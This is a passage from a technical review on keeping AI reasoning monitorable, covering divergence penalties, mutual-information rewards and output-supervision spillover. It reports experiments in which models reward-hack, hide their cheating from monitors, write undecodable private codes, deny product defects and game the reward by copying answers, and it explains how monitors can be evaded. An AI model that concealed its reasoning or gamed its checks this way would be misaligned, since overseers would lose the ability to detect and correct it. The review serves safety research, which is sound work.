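Both were right, and how much it matters depends on the amount of divergence. If the reference model would use either phrasing half the time, sending one yes-or-no fact by choosing between them adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A limit of 0.02 nats is therefore too small for even one such fact to pass reliably, while a limit of 20 nats has room for 28.

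A more recent method, from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), varies the penalty within the reasoning to make it more efficient. It separates core reasoning tokens from redundant ones. Core tokens always keep the usual penalty. Once a response exceeds its length limit, redundant tokens lose the penalty, and a separate term lowers their probability. The method shows that training code can apply different penalties to different reasoning tokens. However, it was not designed to keep the reasoning informative for a monitor, and a monitor could need some of what it removes as redundant.

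### What a divergence limit guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on divergence into a limit on behaviour. For any event $E$ that depends only on the reasoning,

$$\left|\pi(E) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(E)\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reasoning}}/2}$$

If the reasoning divergence is at most 0.02 nats per response, the probability of any event that depends only on the reasoning can change by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1. The event could be a monitor flagging the text or a human reader failing to understand it. A monitor that flags 30% of the reference model's reasoning will flag between 20% and 40% of the trained model's on the same prompts. The plan's main advantage is that this bound holds for every monitor that reads only the reasoning, including ones nobody has built yet.

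The bound is useful only when the divergence is very small. It reaches 1 at 2 nats and 3.2 at 20 nats, and a bound of 1 or more puts no limit on a probability. Yet 20 nats over 2,000 tokens of reasoning is only 0.01 nats per token. A limit of 0.02 nats on the same text would allow an average of 0.00001 nats per token.

Even a few useful changes can make the guarantee very weak. Suppose a response contains four of the stop-or-retry decisions that Zhao and colleagues analysed. If training moves each of them from 50/50 to 90/10 and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 1.5 nats. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the monitor's flag rate changes by no more than about 86 percentage points.

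A moderate limit can still protect legibility when it is too loose to give a meaningful guarantee about monitors. A budget of 20 nats allows only about four tokens that had a 1% chance under the reference model, which rules out reasoning written throughout in an improbable code. A few revealing sentences could still disappear.

Even a limit of 0.02 nats leaves gaps. The limit is usually an average over prompts, so training could concentrate all of the allowed divergence on the 1% of prompts where cheating raises reward. The divergence on those prompts would be 2 nats, large enough that the bound rules nothing out where overseers need it. Training can also remove rare disclosures with little divergence. If the reference model's reasoning admits to cheating in 1% of responses, never admitting it adds only 0.01 nats. The flag rate falls by one percentage point, well within the permitted change,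 but the monitor misses every case it used to catch.

### What the model does after the reasoning

The guarantee covers only which reasoning appears, not the output that follows it. Suppose a monitor passes 95% of the reference model's reasoning as harmless, and the model cheats 1% of the time after reasoning that passes. Training could raise that 1% to 100% without changing the reasoning, and the monitor would still pass 95% of it.

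An anchor on the reasoning fixes which texts appear but leaves their link to behaviour free to change. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite gap. Its method constrains the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving old reasoning a new private meaning, but this "does not fix which CoTs the model produces".

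Sullivan and Koller raise a related objection to anchoring. They prove that any cap on language drift also caps the reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers. They also measure divergence from human language to the model, the reverse of the training penalty. This measure grows without limit as the model stops giving wrong answers that people would sometimes give. Under the usual penalty, always giving an answer that the reference model gives 42% of the time adds only 0.87 nats. Sullivan and Koller also don't establish how steeply reward rises with drift on practical tasks.

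Their comment on moving only the answers is more damaging. On a problem that people find very hard, human-like reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. If training keeps the reasoning human-like but makes the answers correct, the model writes mistaken arguments followed by right answers, and the reasoning no longer means what it appears to mean. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on how artificial agents learn to communicate, describes a similar change as pragmatic drift: a speaker and a listener adapt to each other until a message means something different to them than to a human reader. A reasoning model is both speaker and listener, since it writes the reasoning and then acts on it.

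The objection is weaker on easier tasks. If the reference model often reasons correctly but then gives a wrong answer, changing only the answer makes it more consistent with the reasoning. Anchoring the reasoning is most defensible when the reference model already reasons well enough, and least defensible when the model has to learn a new way to solve the problem during training.

### Choosing the reference model

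Everything the anchor preserves comes from the reference model, including its faults. Sullivan and Koller define drift relative to an ideal distribution of human language, which nobody can compute, so a developer has to pick a substitute.

A base model, trained only to predict text, is perhaps the closest to that ideal. But base models seldom write long solutions with checks and retries, so a strong anchor to one would suppress those habits along with the strange wording. A supervised checkpoint has already learned the reasoning format from examples, so reinforcement learning has less to change. But it has also learned the examples' defects, and if they came from another reasoning model with an odd private style, the anchor would preserve that style.

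The developer could instead use a separate teacher chosen for its clear reasoning. Comparing probabilities token by token is simplest if both models have the same vocabulary, and running a larger teacher over every response takes a lot of compute. The divergence also starts above zero, because the model in training never wrote like the teacher. The penalty then changes the reasoning from the first step, and the divergence exceeds a tight limit before training begins. A copy of the starting model with extra instructions has the same vocabulary as the model in training and should start much closer to it.

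### Distilling a guided teacher into the reasoning

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, used such a copy in October 2026. They wanted models to say in their reasoning when something in the prompt had influenced them. Their prompts came in pairs, one plain and one with an intervention: extra evidence, a suggested answer, or an incentive to underperform or deceive. One of their three methods trains only the reasoning tokens:

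1. The model in training, called the student, writes reasoning and an answer.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that text. It does this once with the student's prompt and once with private guidance that favours explaining what part the intervention played.
3. The method blends the two sets of probabilities into a target.
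4. An update moves the student's reasoning towards the target, most strongly where the guidance changed the teacher's predictions. It leaves out the tokens of the final answer.

On plain prompts the target is simply the starting model's own predictions.

Fu and colleagues tested three models with three monitors on twelve tasks. Their score multiplies the share of influenced responses a monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced ones it clears. Some responses would have come out the same without the intervention, so they can't measure the share caught directly and instead calculate an upper and a lower bound. Suppose the targeted behaviour occurs in 80% of runs with the intervention and 20% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of the intervention runs that show the behaviour. The monitor then catches between 47% and 80% of the cases the intervention caused. The table gives the gains from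 reasoning-only training, in points out of 100, with the upper-bound score first and the lower-bound score second.

| Model | Monitor: Qwen3-32B | Monitor: Llama3.3-70B | Monitor: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.2 / 5.9 | 8.9 / 7.8 | 6.6 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 / 1.7 | 5.4 / 4.1 | 0.9 / 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 7.6 / 4.3 | 2.8 / −0.2 | 11.4 / 9.3 |

The average gains are 5.3 and 4.3 points. The other two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a monitor's verdict in the reward, also train the answer tokens. They gained more on average, 7.9 and 9.3 points on the upper-bound score, but differences in training data, budget and tuning prevent a fair comparison.

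The choice of reference matters in one of their examples, where anchoring to the starting model would have preserved a misleading refusal. The prompt describes a VPN app that claims to protect privacy but collects user data, and warns that downloads may fall unless the marketing stresses privacy. The original Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive people for the sake of downloads, then advertised the app's privacy. After reasoning-only training it still advertised privacy, but its reasoning connected that choice to the pressure for downloads. The three monitors detected the influence of that pressure in 1 of 12 judgments of the original reasoning and in all 12 after training.

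Unlike an ordinary anchor, which resists changes that a reward is pushing for, this training deliberately moves the reasoning away from where it started. Only the plain prompts and the unguided half of the blend pull towards the starting model. The loss also measures divergence from the target to the student, the reverse of the usual penalty. Most importantly, the training included no task reward on the answers. The results show that a divergence loss on the reasoning alone can make it more informative, but they leave open whether such a loss would still work if the model were also rewarded for cheating. Fu and colleagues also did not test models that had been told to conceal their reasons or evade a monitor. A developer could test the plan much more directly by putting the guided teacher in the place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the reasoning penalty and training on an outcome reward as well.

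## The case for holding the outputs and letting the reasoning move

Anchoring the reasoning leaves a model free to change what it does afterwards. The opposite allocation sets $\beta_a$ high and $\beta_r$ close to zero, so training can change the reasoning but not what follows from it. Anwar and colleagues make the main case for this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. A monitor uses the reasoning to predict the output, so they protect the step from reasoning to output and let the wording of the reasoning change.

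With a strong penalty on the outputs, a model can earn more reward only by writing reasoning that would also have led the reference model to better outputs. In the mathematics example, a $\beta_a$ of 5 and a $\beta_r$ close to zero make the model reason carefully every time, which raises its accuracy to 92%, from 42% for the reference model. The reasoning diverges by 1.61 nats and the answers by 0.002. The same applies to cheating. If the reference model disables tests only after writing that it will, the trained model has to write that too before it can disable them. But if the reference model sometimes disables tests after an innocent-looking plan, training can favour those plans.

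### Two constraints on the outputs

A developer could hold the outputs in two ways. A marginal constraint compares the outputs after averaging over all the reasoning that might precede them:

$$D\big(\pi(o \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\big) \le \epsilon$$

A conditional constraint compares them after the same reasoning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\Big[D\big(\pi(o \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)\big)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

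Here $D$ is any measure of divergence and $\epsilon$ is the budget. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the conditional constraint limits the output term of the chain rule.

The difference matters because a model can develop a private code, in which a piece of reasoning comes to mean something that an outside reader would not see in it. Suppose the reference model begins its reasoning with "Let me think" or "Let me see", each half the time, and the choice has no connection with what it does next. Training then creates a connection:

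| | Disables tests after "Let me think" | Disables tests after "Let me see" | Disables tests overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trained model | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The overall rate is the same, so the marginal divergence is zero and a marginal constraint permits the code. The conditional KL divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

Anwar and colleagues use a conditional constraint, and they measure divergence with chi-squared instead of KL:

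$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}-1\right)^2\right]$$

For a yes-or-no event whose probability moves from $q$ to $p$, the chi-squared divergence is $(p-q)^2/(q(1-q))$. It rises much faster than KL when a model starts doing things the reference model rarely did. If a model always produces an output that had a 1% chance under the reference model, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 99.

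Their experiments use budgets between 0.2 and 1. The code in the table has a chi-squared divergence of exactly 1, so the loosest budget would allow it. A budget of 0.4 would allow a weaker version, in which the model disables the tests 82% of the time after one phrase and 18% after the other. Reversing an established meaning requires a much larger budget. If the reference model disables tests 95% of the time after announcing that it will and 5% of the time after promising a repair, swapping the two rates gives a divergence of 17. The constraint is therefore much better at preserving the meaning of plainly stated plans than at preventing incidental wording from taking on new meanings.

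Holding the outputs also narrows the main gap left by an anchor on the reasoning. If the reference model cheats 1% of the time after reasoning that passes a monitor, a conditional budget of 0.4 caps the trained model's rate at about 7%. As with a limit on the reasoning, training could use the whole budget on a few prompts. If only one prompt in 100 offered a chance to cheat, the cap for those prompts would rise to 64%.

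The conditional constraint is also easier to compute. It requires only the two models' probabilities for an output the model has just written, whereas the marginal constraint requires an average over all possible reasoning. But the conditional constraint doesn't keep overall behaviour fixed, because a model that changes how often it writes each kind of reasoning will also change how often it produces each kind of output.

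### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Freeing the reasoning would not by itself make it informative, so Anwar and colleagues add a reward based on mutual information. The mutual information $I(O;Z \mid X)$ is the average amount that the reasoning $Z$ reveals about the output $O$ to someone who already knows the prompt $X$. It is zero if the model would produce the same distribution of outputs after any reasoning.

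The idea comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They consider a property $Y$ that depends only on the prompt and the output, such as whether a program cheats, and split the mutual information in two:

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(O;Z \mid X,Y) + I(Y;Z \mid X)$$

Of the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, only the term $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ helps a monitor detect cheating. The rest might concern variable names or style. Reading the reasoning provably raises the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$ over reading the prompt alone. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Mutual information between the reasoning and the output is therefore necessary for this kind of monitoring, but not sufficient.

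Real monitors fall short of the best possible one because they may misjudge which output the reasoning will lead to (the information gap) or whether that output counts as cheating (elicitation error). Reasoning in a private code widens the information gap.

In these earlier experiments, Anwar and colleagues added the mutual-information reward to ordinary reinforcement learning. The task rewards had loopholes, and the models also earned a reward when a monitor judged their reasoning innocent. One task was to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Any statement that compiled earned the task reward, even a trivial one. On this task, the mutual-information reward raised the coverage score of the reasoning from 0.97 to 2.47 out of 4. Coverage rose from 1.67 to 2.60 on a coding task and from 3.27 to 3.33 on a mathematics task. Legibility stayed above 3.9 on all three.

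A fourth task produced something close to a private code. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, earned rewards for solving equations and for leading a monitor to predict that it would fail. Without the mutual-information reward, it left steps out of its reasoning. This fooled the monitor almost every time, but accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. With the reward, five runs went three different ways:

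- One run wrote complete, legible reasoning and no longer fooled the monitor.
- Three runs partly fooled it, sometimes by including mistakes that the model ignored when it gave its answer.
- One run wrote text that the monitor could not decode. It had by far the highest mutual information, although it mostly failed the equations.

In the run with undecodable text, the monitor had instructions to accept incomplete reasoning, so leaving out steps no longer worked. No run had a conditional penalty. The reward measures how well the model can predict its own output from the reasoning, so a code that only the model can decode scores as well as plain English.

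### How the method trains each segment

The newer method adds the conditional penalty and drops the task and monitor rewards. It is a separate stage of training, and its reference model is the model at the start of that stage. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of $n$ pairs of reasoning and output. On the coding task, $n$ is 8.
2. The training code computes the probability of each output after its own reasoning and after every other piece of reasoning in the group. The reward for pair $i$ is
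$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\ln\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x,z_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x,z_k)}$$
where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens.
3. The code caps the rewards at the group's 75th percentile, then standardizes them. Making the most informative reasoning even more informative earns nothing, so training concentrates on the rest.
4. The reward changes the probabilities of reasoning tokens only.
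5. The chi-squared penalty acts on output tokens only and pulls their probabilities back towards the reference model's.
6. A controller adjusts the multiplier $\beta$ to keep the measured divergence near $\epsilon$. The reward has weight $1/(1+\beta)$ and the penalty $\beta/(1+\beta)$, so a heavier penalty also weakens the reward.

If one of eight outputs is likely after its own reasoning but almost impossible after the reasoning for the other seven, its reward is about $\ln 8$, or 2.08, before division by length. If it is equally likely after all eight pieces of reasoning, its reward is zero.

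The mutual-information reward never acts directly on the output tokens. They drift mainly because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, and the penalty counteracts this drift. The method also needs no labels or monitor, so it avoids training against a monitor, as Anwar and colleagues point out.

### Revelation and replacement

Suppose a model usually cheats while its reasoning looks innocent. Its reasoning can become more informative in two ways. In revelation, the model still cheats but describes the cheat. In replacement, it shifts to ordinary reasoning followed by an honest solution. The conditional constraint permits both, because the model can achieve either by choosing different reasoning. A marginal constraint would allow revelation but limit replacement, because replacement changes the overall rate of cheating.

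Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the reasoning either describes a cheat or doesn't, and the program either cheats or doesn't. The mutual information is 0.69 nats if half the runs cheat openly and the other half are honest throughout, but it is also 0.69 nats if the model cheats exactly when its reasoning looks innocent. Because the reward is the same in both cases, the method relies on the conditional penalty to preserve the usual meanings. The objective also doesn't favour replacement over revelation. The result depends on which combinations of reasoning and output the reference model already produces, and how easily training can reach them.

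Their coding experiment shows both. It uses MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The model sees two tests, and a third is hidden. A program counts as a hack if it passes the visible tests but fails the full set. The starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that earlier training had rewarded for passing the visible tests and evading a monitor. In one example, its reasoning gives the correct formula for tetrahedral numbers, but its program returns only 35 for the fifth and 56 for the sixth, the two values in the tests. After the new training, one model submitted almost the same program, but in its reasoning it described the two special cases and noted that the program covered no others.

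The table gives averages over three to five runs for each kind of training, with a budget of 0.4 wherever the penalty applies. False alarms are the share of other programs that the monitor flagged.

| Training | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks caught | False alarms | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
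| Without the output penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |
| Without the cap on rewards | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 182 |
| Reward for length alone | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |

The full method cut undetected hacks from 85% of all responses to 17%, mostly because the model hacked less. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining hacks. On prompts where both the starting model and the retrained model hacked, the monitor caught 37.8% of hacks after training, compared with less than 2% before, so the model didn't simply keep the hacks that were easiest to catch. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement either, since a reward for length alone produced reasoning just as long but a catch rate of only 3.9%.

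The case for the output penalty is less clear. Without it, the monitor caught more of the hacks, and undetected hacks fell to 5% of responses. On Guan and colleagues' measure of monitorability, training without the penalty scored about 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the full method. With the penalty, the model wrote more correct programs and the monitor raised fewer false alarms. Results without the penalty also varied widely, with a standard error of 12 percentage points on the share of correct programs.

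A crossed test separates changes in the reasoning from changes in what follows it. Anwar and colleagues took reasoning from one model and had another write the program. The figures are the shares of correct programs:

| Reasoning written by | Program written by | Full method | Without the output penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Starting model | Retrained model | 10.8% | 12.3% |
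| Retrained model | Starting model | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Retrained model | Retrained model | 48.2% | 22.4% |

With the full method, nearly all the improvement came from the reasoning. Given the new reasoning, the starting model wrote correct programs about as often as the retrained one. This is replacement, and it relied on an existing link between honest reasoning and correct programs. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had made openly described hacks hard for the model to produce, because the monitor penalized them, but had left ordinary solutions available.

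The test doesn't show that the penalty prevented a private code. Without the penalty, changing which model wrote the program changed the success rate by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.3. The larger difference was in the reasoning, which led the starting model to a correct program 47.6% of the time with the penalty and 25.9% without it. The penalty may have helped partly by weakening the reward and so keeping the reasoning from changing too much.

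The reasoning also came to describe the program more accurately. A language model judged that the reasoning matched the program in 6.8% of cases before training and 78.6% after. Among the retrained models' hacks in this comparison, the monitor caught 65 of the 88 that matched their reasoning and 6 of the 56 that didn't.

### Deception, compression and unsafe requests

A customer-support experiment started from a version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects without explaining why in its reasoning. After training with the full method, denials of real defects fell from 55.6% of responses to 24.5%, and the share of those denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The reasoning stayed about the same length. The results are averages of two runs, whose denial rates differed by about 22 percentage points. Without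 the output penalty, the denials disappeared. The reference model was the deceptive model, so the penalty may have preserved some of the deception. A conditional constraint can preserve the reference model's faults, as an anchor on the reasoning can.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether their method could restore steps that a model had learned to omit. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning on science questions, and a score combining coverage and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method raised it to 3.66 and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, which was not in the training, it recovered only 24% of the loss. On those problems, a reward for length did at least as well on the score but used more tokens. Without the output penalty, accuracy on the science questions was 27%, compared with 47% for the full method, and the reasoning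 was almost four times as long.

The method also helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. A monitor read part of the reasoning the model wrote in response to harmful requests, then predicted whether the answer would be unsafe. The table shows the monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe answers.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Full method | Without the output penalty | Reward for length alone |
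|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 81.3% | 58.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 64.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 75.6% | 61.4% |

The gains came with slightly shorter reasoning, partly because the model wrote fewer plans it didn't carry out. On HarmBench, among partial reasoning that led to a safe answer, the share containing a plan to comply with the harmful request fell from 69% to 24%. Dropping the output penalty made prediction easier here too, but it also changed behaviour much more. Unsafe answers fell from 22–31% to 3–6% across the three benchmarks. That is welcome when the behaviour is harmful, but the science questions show that dropping the penalty can also destroy useful abilities.

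### Where the approach could fail

The conditional constraint preserves what the reasoning means to the reference model, which may differ from what it means to a monitor. If the reference model can read French or a simple cipher, the trained model could switch to either without changing its outputs or raising the penalty. Neither the constraint nor the reward directly protects legibility. Legibility stayed high in most of these experiments, but the undecodable run shows that this is not guaranteed.

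A model might also raise its mutual information by copying the answer into its reasoning, which would add nothing for a monitor that already reads the outputs. After the coding experiment, about 35% of the reasoning contained copied program text, but removing it lowered the share of hacks caught only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Copying could become more common in models with knowledge of how the reward works. Anwar and colleagues tested this in their earlier paper by training GPT-OSS-120B with different prompts. With a standard prompt, 3.8% of its reasoning contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt explained that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1%. The estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter, although a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses.

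The method may have less effect on better models. If the reference model would give the same outputs whatever it wrote first, a strict conditional constraint forces the mutual information to zero, and no change to the reasoning can raise it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Such models may still follow their written plans but depend on them less.

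These experiments also don't show what happens when a developer only stops penalizing changes in the reasoning. The mutual-information reward trained the reasoning to be more informative, and no task reward pushed it in another direction. A run at the UK AI Security Institute that penalized divergence only on the outputs is a closer test of removing the penalty alone. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

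Anwar and colleagues also leave the extension to long agent runs to future work. Scoring every output against every piece of reasoning takes 64 comparisons for a group of eight, which is manageable when each response has one output. In an agent run, every tool call follows its own history of reasoning and tool results, so sampling and scoring alternatives at each step would take much more compute.

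## The case for separating the training signals

Anchoring the reasoning and holding the outputs both rely on a divergence penalty. A third view is that such a penalty is the wrong tool, because the reward puts pressure on the reasoning even when the grader reads only the output, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure. A developer could instead stop the reward for one segment from training the other.

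### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

Suppose a grader gives a task reward $R$ for a correct output and subtracts a penalty $P$ if the output mentions something undesirable, such as copying the answer from a file. The policy gradient, the average direction in which training moves the parameters, then has four terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\ln\pi(z \mid x) + R\,\nabla\ln\pi(o \mid x,z) - P\,\nabla\ln\pi(z \mid x) - P\,\nabla\ln\pi(o \mid x,z)\big]$$

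Here $\nabla\ln\pi(z \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the probability of the reasoning $z$, and $\nabla\ln\pi(o \mid x,z)$ is the corresponding direction for the output $o$.

The developer adds the penalty to get the term $-P\,\nabla\ln\pi(o \mid x,z)$, which makes penalized outputs rarer. But the same parameters also produce the reasoning, so a model that learns not to mention the file in its answers may stop mentioning it anywhere. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) calls this parametric spillover.

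The term $-P\,\nabla\ln\pi(z \mid x)$ acts directly on the reasoning, although no grader has read it. Drori and colleagues call its effect conditional spillover. Suppose the model mentions the file in half of its reasoning, and the output mentions the file 80% of the time when the reasoning does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If each mention in the output incurs a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.8 after reasoning that mentions the file and 0.2 after reasoning that doesn't, with an average of 0.5. Relative to that average, reasoning that mentions the file has an advantage of −0.3 and reasoning that doesn't has an advantage of +0.3, so training makes the model mention the file less often in its reasoning.

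The task reward affects the reasoning in the same way, through $R\,\nabla\ln\pi(z \mid x)$, which is how training on outcomes improves reasoning. Preventing the output's reward from affecting the reasoning at all would therefore also prevent this improvement.

### Penalizing the output alone

Drori and colleagues tested for spillover in three settings. In each, the training reward combined a task reward with a penalty on the output. They also applied the penalty's check to the reasoning, but only as a measurement.

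| Setting | Model | Task | What the output must not contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Qwen3-8B | Submit the answer to a puzzle to a checking script; the expected answer is random, so the model has to read it from the script | The word "verifier", or, in other runs, any talk of reading the script |
| Polynomials | A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters | Factor the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative |
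| Hints | Qwen3-4B | Answer a question whose "correct" answer is random but appears in a hint | Any mention of the hint |

Spillover appeared in all three settings, averaged over ten runs. In the terminal setting, the model nearly always submitted the expected answer, which it could find reliably only by reading the script, but its reasoning mentioned this less often. In the hints setting, it kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning.

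The polynomial result is weaker evidence of concealment. The expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning, but a model can factor a derivative without expanding it. The behaviour the monitor was meant to detect was really gone. Drori and colleagues accept that this is a large change in how the model reasons and not obfuscation.

In earlier experiments by the same group, with Qwen3-4B and a similar terminal task, penalizing the phrase "ground truth" almost eliminated it from the reasoning without hurting performance. But the model often called the ground truth the "answer" instead, and in one case the model still mentioned in its reasoning which answer the verifier was expecting. A human reader would have understood that, so searching for a phrase can exaggerate how much information the reasoning has lost.

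A synonym is less likely to fool a language model acting as judge. Early in training against a judge, the model openly wrote in its reasoning that the script contained the answer. Later, it worked on the puzzle again without mentioning the script. It passed 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% without the penalty. In a run four times as long, the pass rate was 87%, and the judge's score for mentions of the script in the reasoning fell to 0.05.

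All these models are small, and none of them needed to write down the cheat to carry it out. The results therefore don't contradict Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity. They concern the other source of useful reasoning, a model's habit of writing down plans when it doesn't have to. Spillover may also be weaker in larger models that distinguish more sharply between their reasoning and their answers.

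### Two ways to block spillover

Drori and colleagues proposed a remedy for each route. One of them, reward targeting, deletes $-P\,\nabla\ln\pi(z \mid x)$ from the update, so the task reward still applies to the reasoning but a penalty on the output no longer does.

The Mind & Face method remedies parametric spillover by using separate models. One model writes the reasoning and the other reads it and writes the output, so training the output model doesn't change the reasoning model's parameters. Separation alone doesn't prevent conditional spillover, because the reasoning model can still get more reward by writing text that leads the output model to unpenalized outputs.

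Together, the two remedies worked best in the terminal setting, where they eliminated spillover and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial setting, they restored most of the expanded derivatives in the reasoning, again with the same training reward. They did much worse in the hint setting, where the reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as without a penalty, but the training reward fell close to zero. Since that reward combines the task reward and the penalty, the fall could reflect wrong answers, outputs that mentioned the hint, or both. Each remedy alone also preserved mentions of the hint and lowered the reward.

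Using two models takes more memory, and the output model has to reprocess the reasoning before it can continue. Without optimization, training in the terminal setting took about 30% longer. Running both models at every step would at most double the computation, and a smaller output model would reduce the overhead.

A less obvious drawback of reward targeting is that it stops a penalty from shaping the reasoning even when the developer wants it to. If the penalty is for dangerous advice, for example, a model may need to reason about the danger in order to avoid it, and reward targeting removes the incentive to learn that. It also requires a reward that can be split into a task part and a penalty part, so it doesn't work with a reward model that gives one score for everything a person might like or dislike about an answer.

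### New tasks and flawed rewards

*Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks* (Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would be enough to apply these remedies only in the few training tasks that penalize outputs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's own belief. The instructions said to ignore the leak, but training rewarded the answer it favoured. After reasoning, the model wrote a summary for the user, and some runs penalized the model if this summary revealed that it had used the leak.

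Each run used three of four such tasks, plus 800 ordinary questions to limit other changes. Hadida and colleagues tested the model on the fourth task and on medical questions in which a user holds a dangerous false belief. Reward hacking rose on these unseen tasks, while the reasoning about it disappeared. In one medical example, the model doubts basic first aid for burns in its reasoning, then picks the user's preferred remedy, essential oils. Other reasoning was empty, or looked like an ordinary attempt at the question that happened to end at the rewarded answer.

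The published training curves come from the clearest of four runs, so they show that the effect can carry over but not how often it does. In the runs that penalized summaries, no grader checked the reasoning for hacking, but the reward included a term for the reasoning's length, so the reasoning was under some direct pressure. The experiment also doesn't separate the two routes. Still, if concealment learned in one task carries over to others, a single unprotected task could undo the protection elsewhere.

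Some failures occur without a penalty on disclosure that could be separated from the other training signals. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes training three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. The rewards favoured responses over a stated word limit, a preference for text from one company's model, and code that passed some tests but failed others. No grader penalized disclosure. The models hacked in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward, and a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, some responses were three times the limit, even though the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it.

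Reward targeting would change nothing here, because there is no $P$ to remove. Separate models might not help either, because the reasoning was already about the instructions and nothing in the reward favoured describing what the output would do instead. Giving the model something to disclose did help. A second language model inferred a description of the reward from earlier training responses. In a new run, the model wrote half of its responses to each question with that description in the prompt, then learned to produce the better-scored ones without it. The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%, but it also raised more false alarms about models trained on a correct reward.

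### Masks and adapters with other purposes

Several groups already separate training signals by segment, though they do it to improve capability. The simplest tool is a gradient mask, which multiplies each token's update by 1 or 0. Ye and colleagues mask the answer tokens, so a reward based on agreement between answers trains only the reasoning. This is nearly the opposite of reward targeting, which keeps part of the output's reward from training the reasoning.

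As with Qwen2.5-7B, the method brought two smaller models close to the results of training with known answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 35.2%, compared with 35.6% when trained with known answers, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 31.2%, compared with 31.5%. Removing the mask lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 1.1 points on average, but brought back the collapse into repeated answers. With a partial mask, training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the reward's gradient, degraded slowly at a half, and collapsed quickly at three-quarters.

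Ye and colleagues also measured divergence separately for each segment. Without the mask, the answer tokens diverged sharply while the reasoning changed much more slowly. With it, divergence on the answer tokens stayed low even though the model was still learning from its reasoning tokens, so in that setting the shared parameters carried little change from the reasoning to the answers. However, spillover runs from the answers to the reasoning, and Ye and colleagues did not measure monitorability.

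In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) train separate parameters for reasoning and tool calls. They freeze the original model and add two adapters (small sets of trainable weights), one active while the model writes reasoning and the other while it writes a tool call. On seven question-answering benchmarks with a search tool, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 33.6% to 39.9%. A single adapter of the same total size did about as well as ordinary training, so the gain came from the separation. The two adapters also nearly matched two fully separate models, which suggests a version of Mind & Face with fewer parameters.

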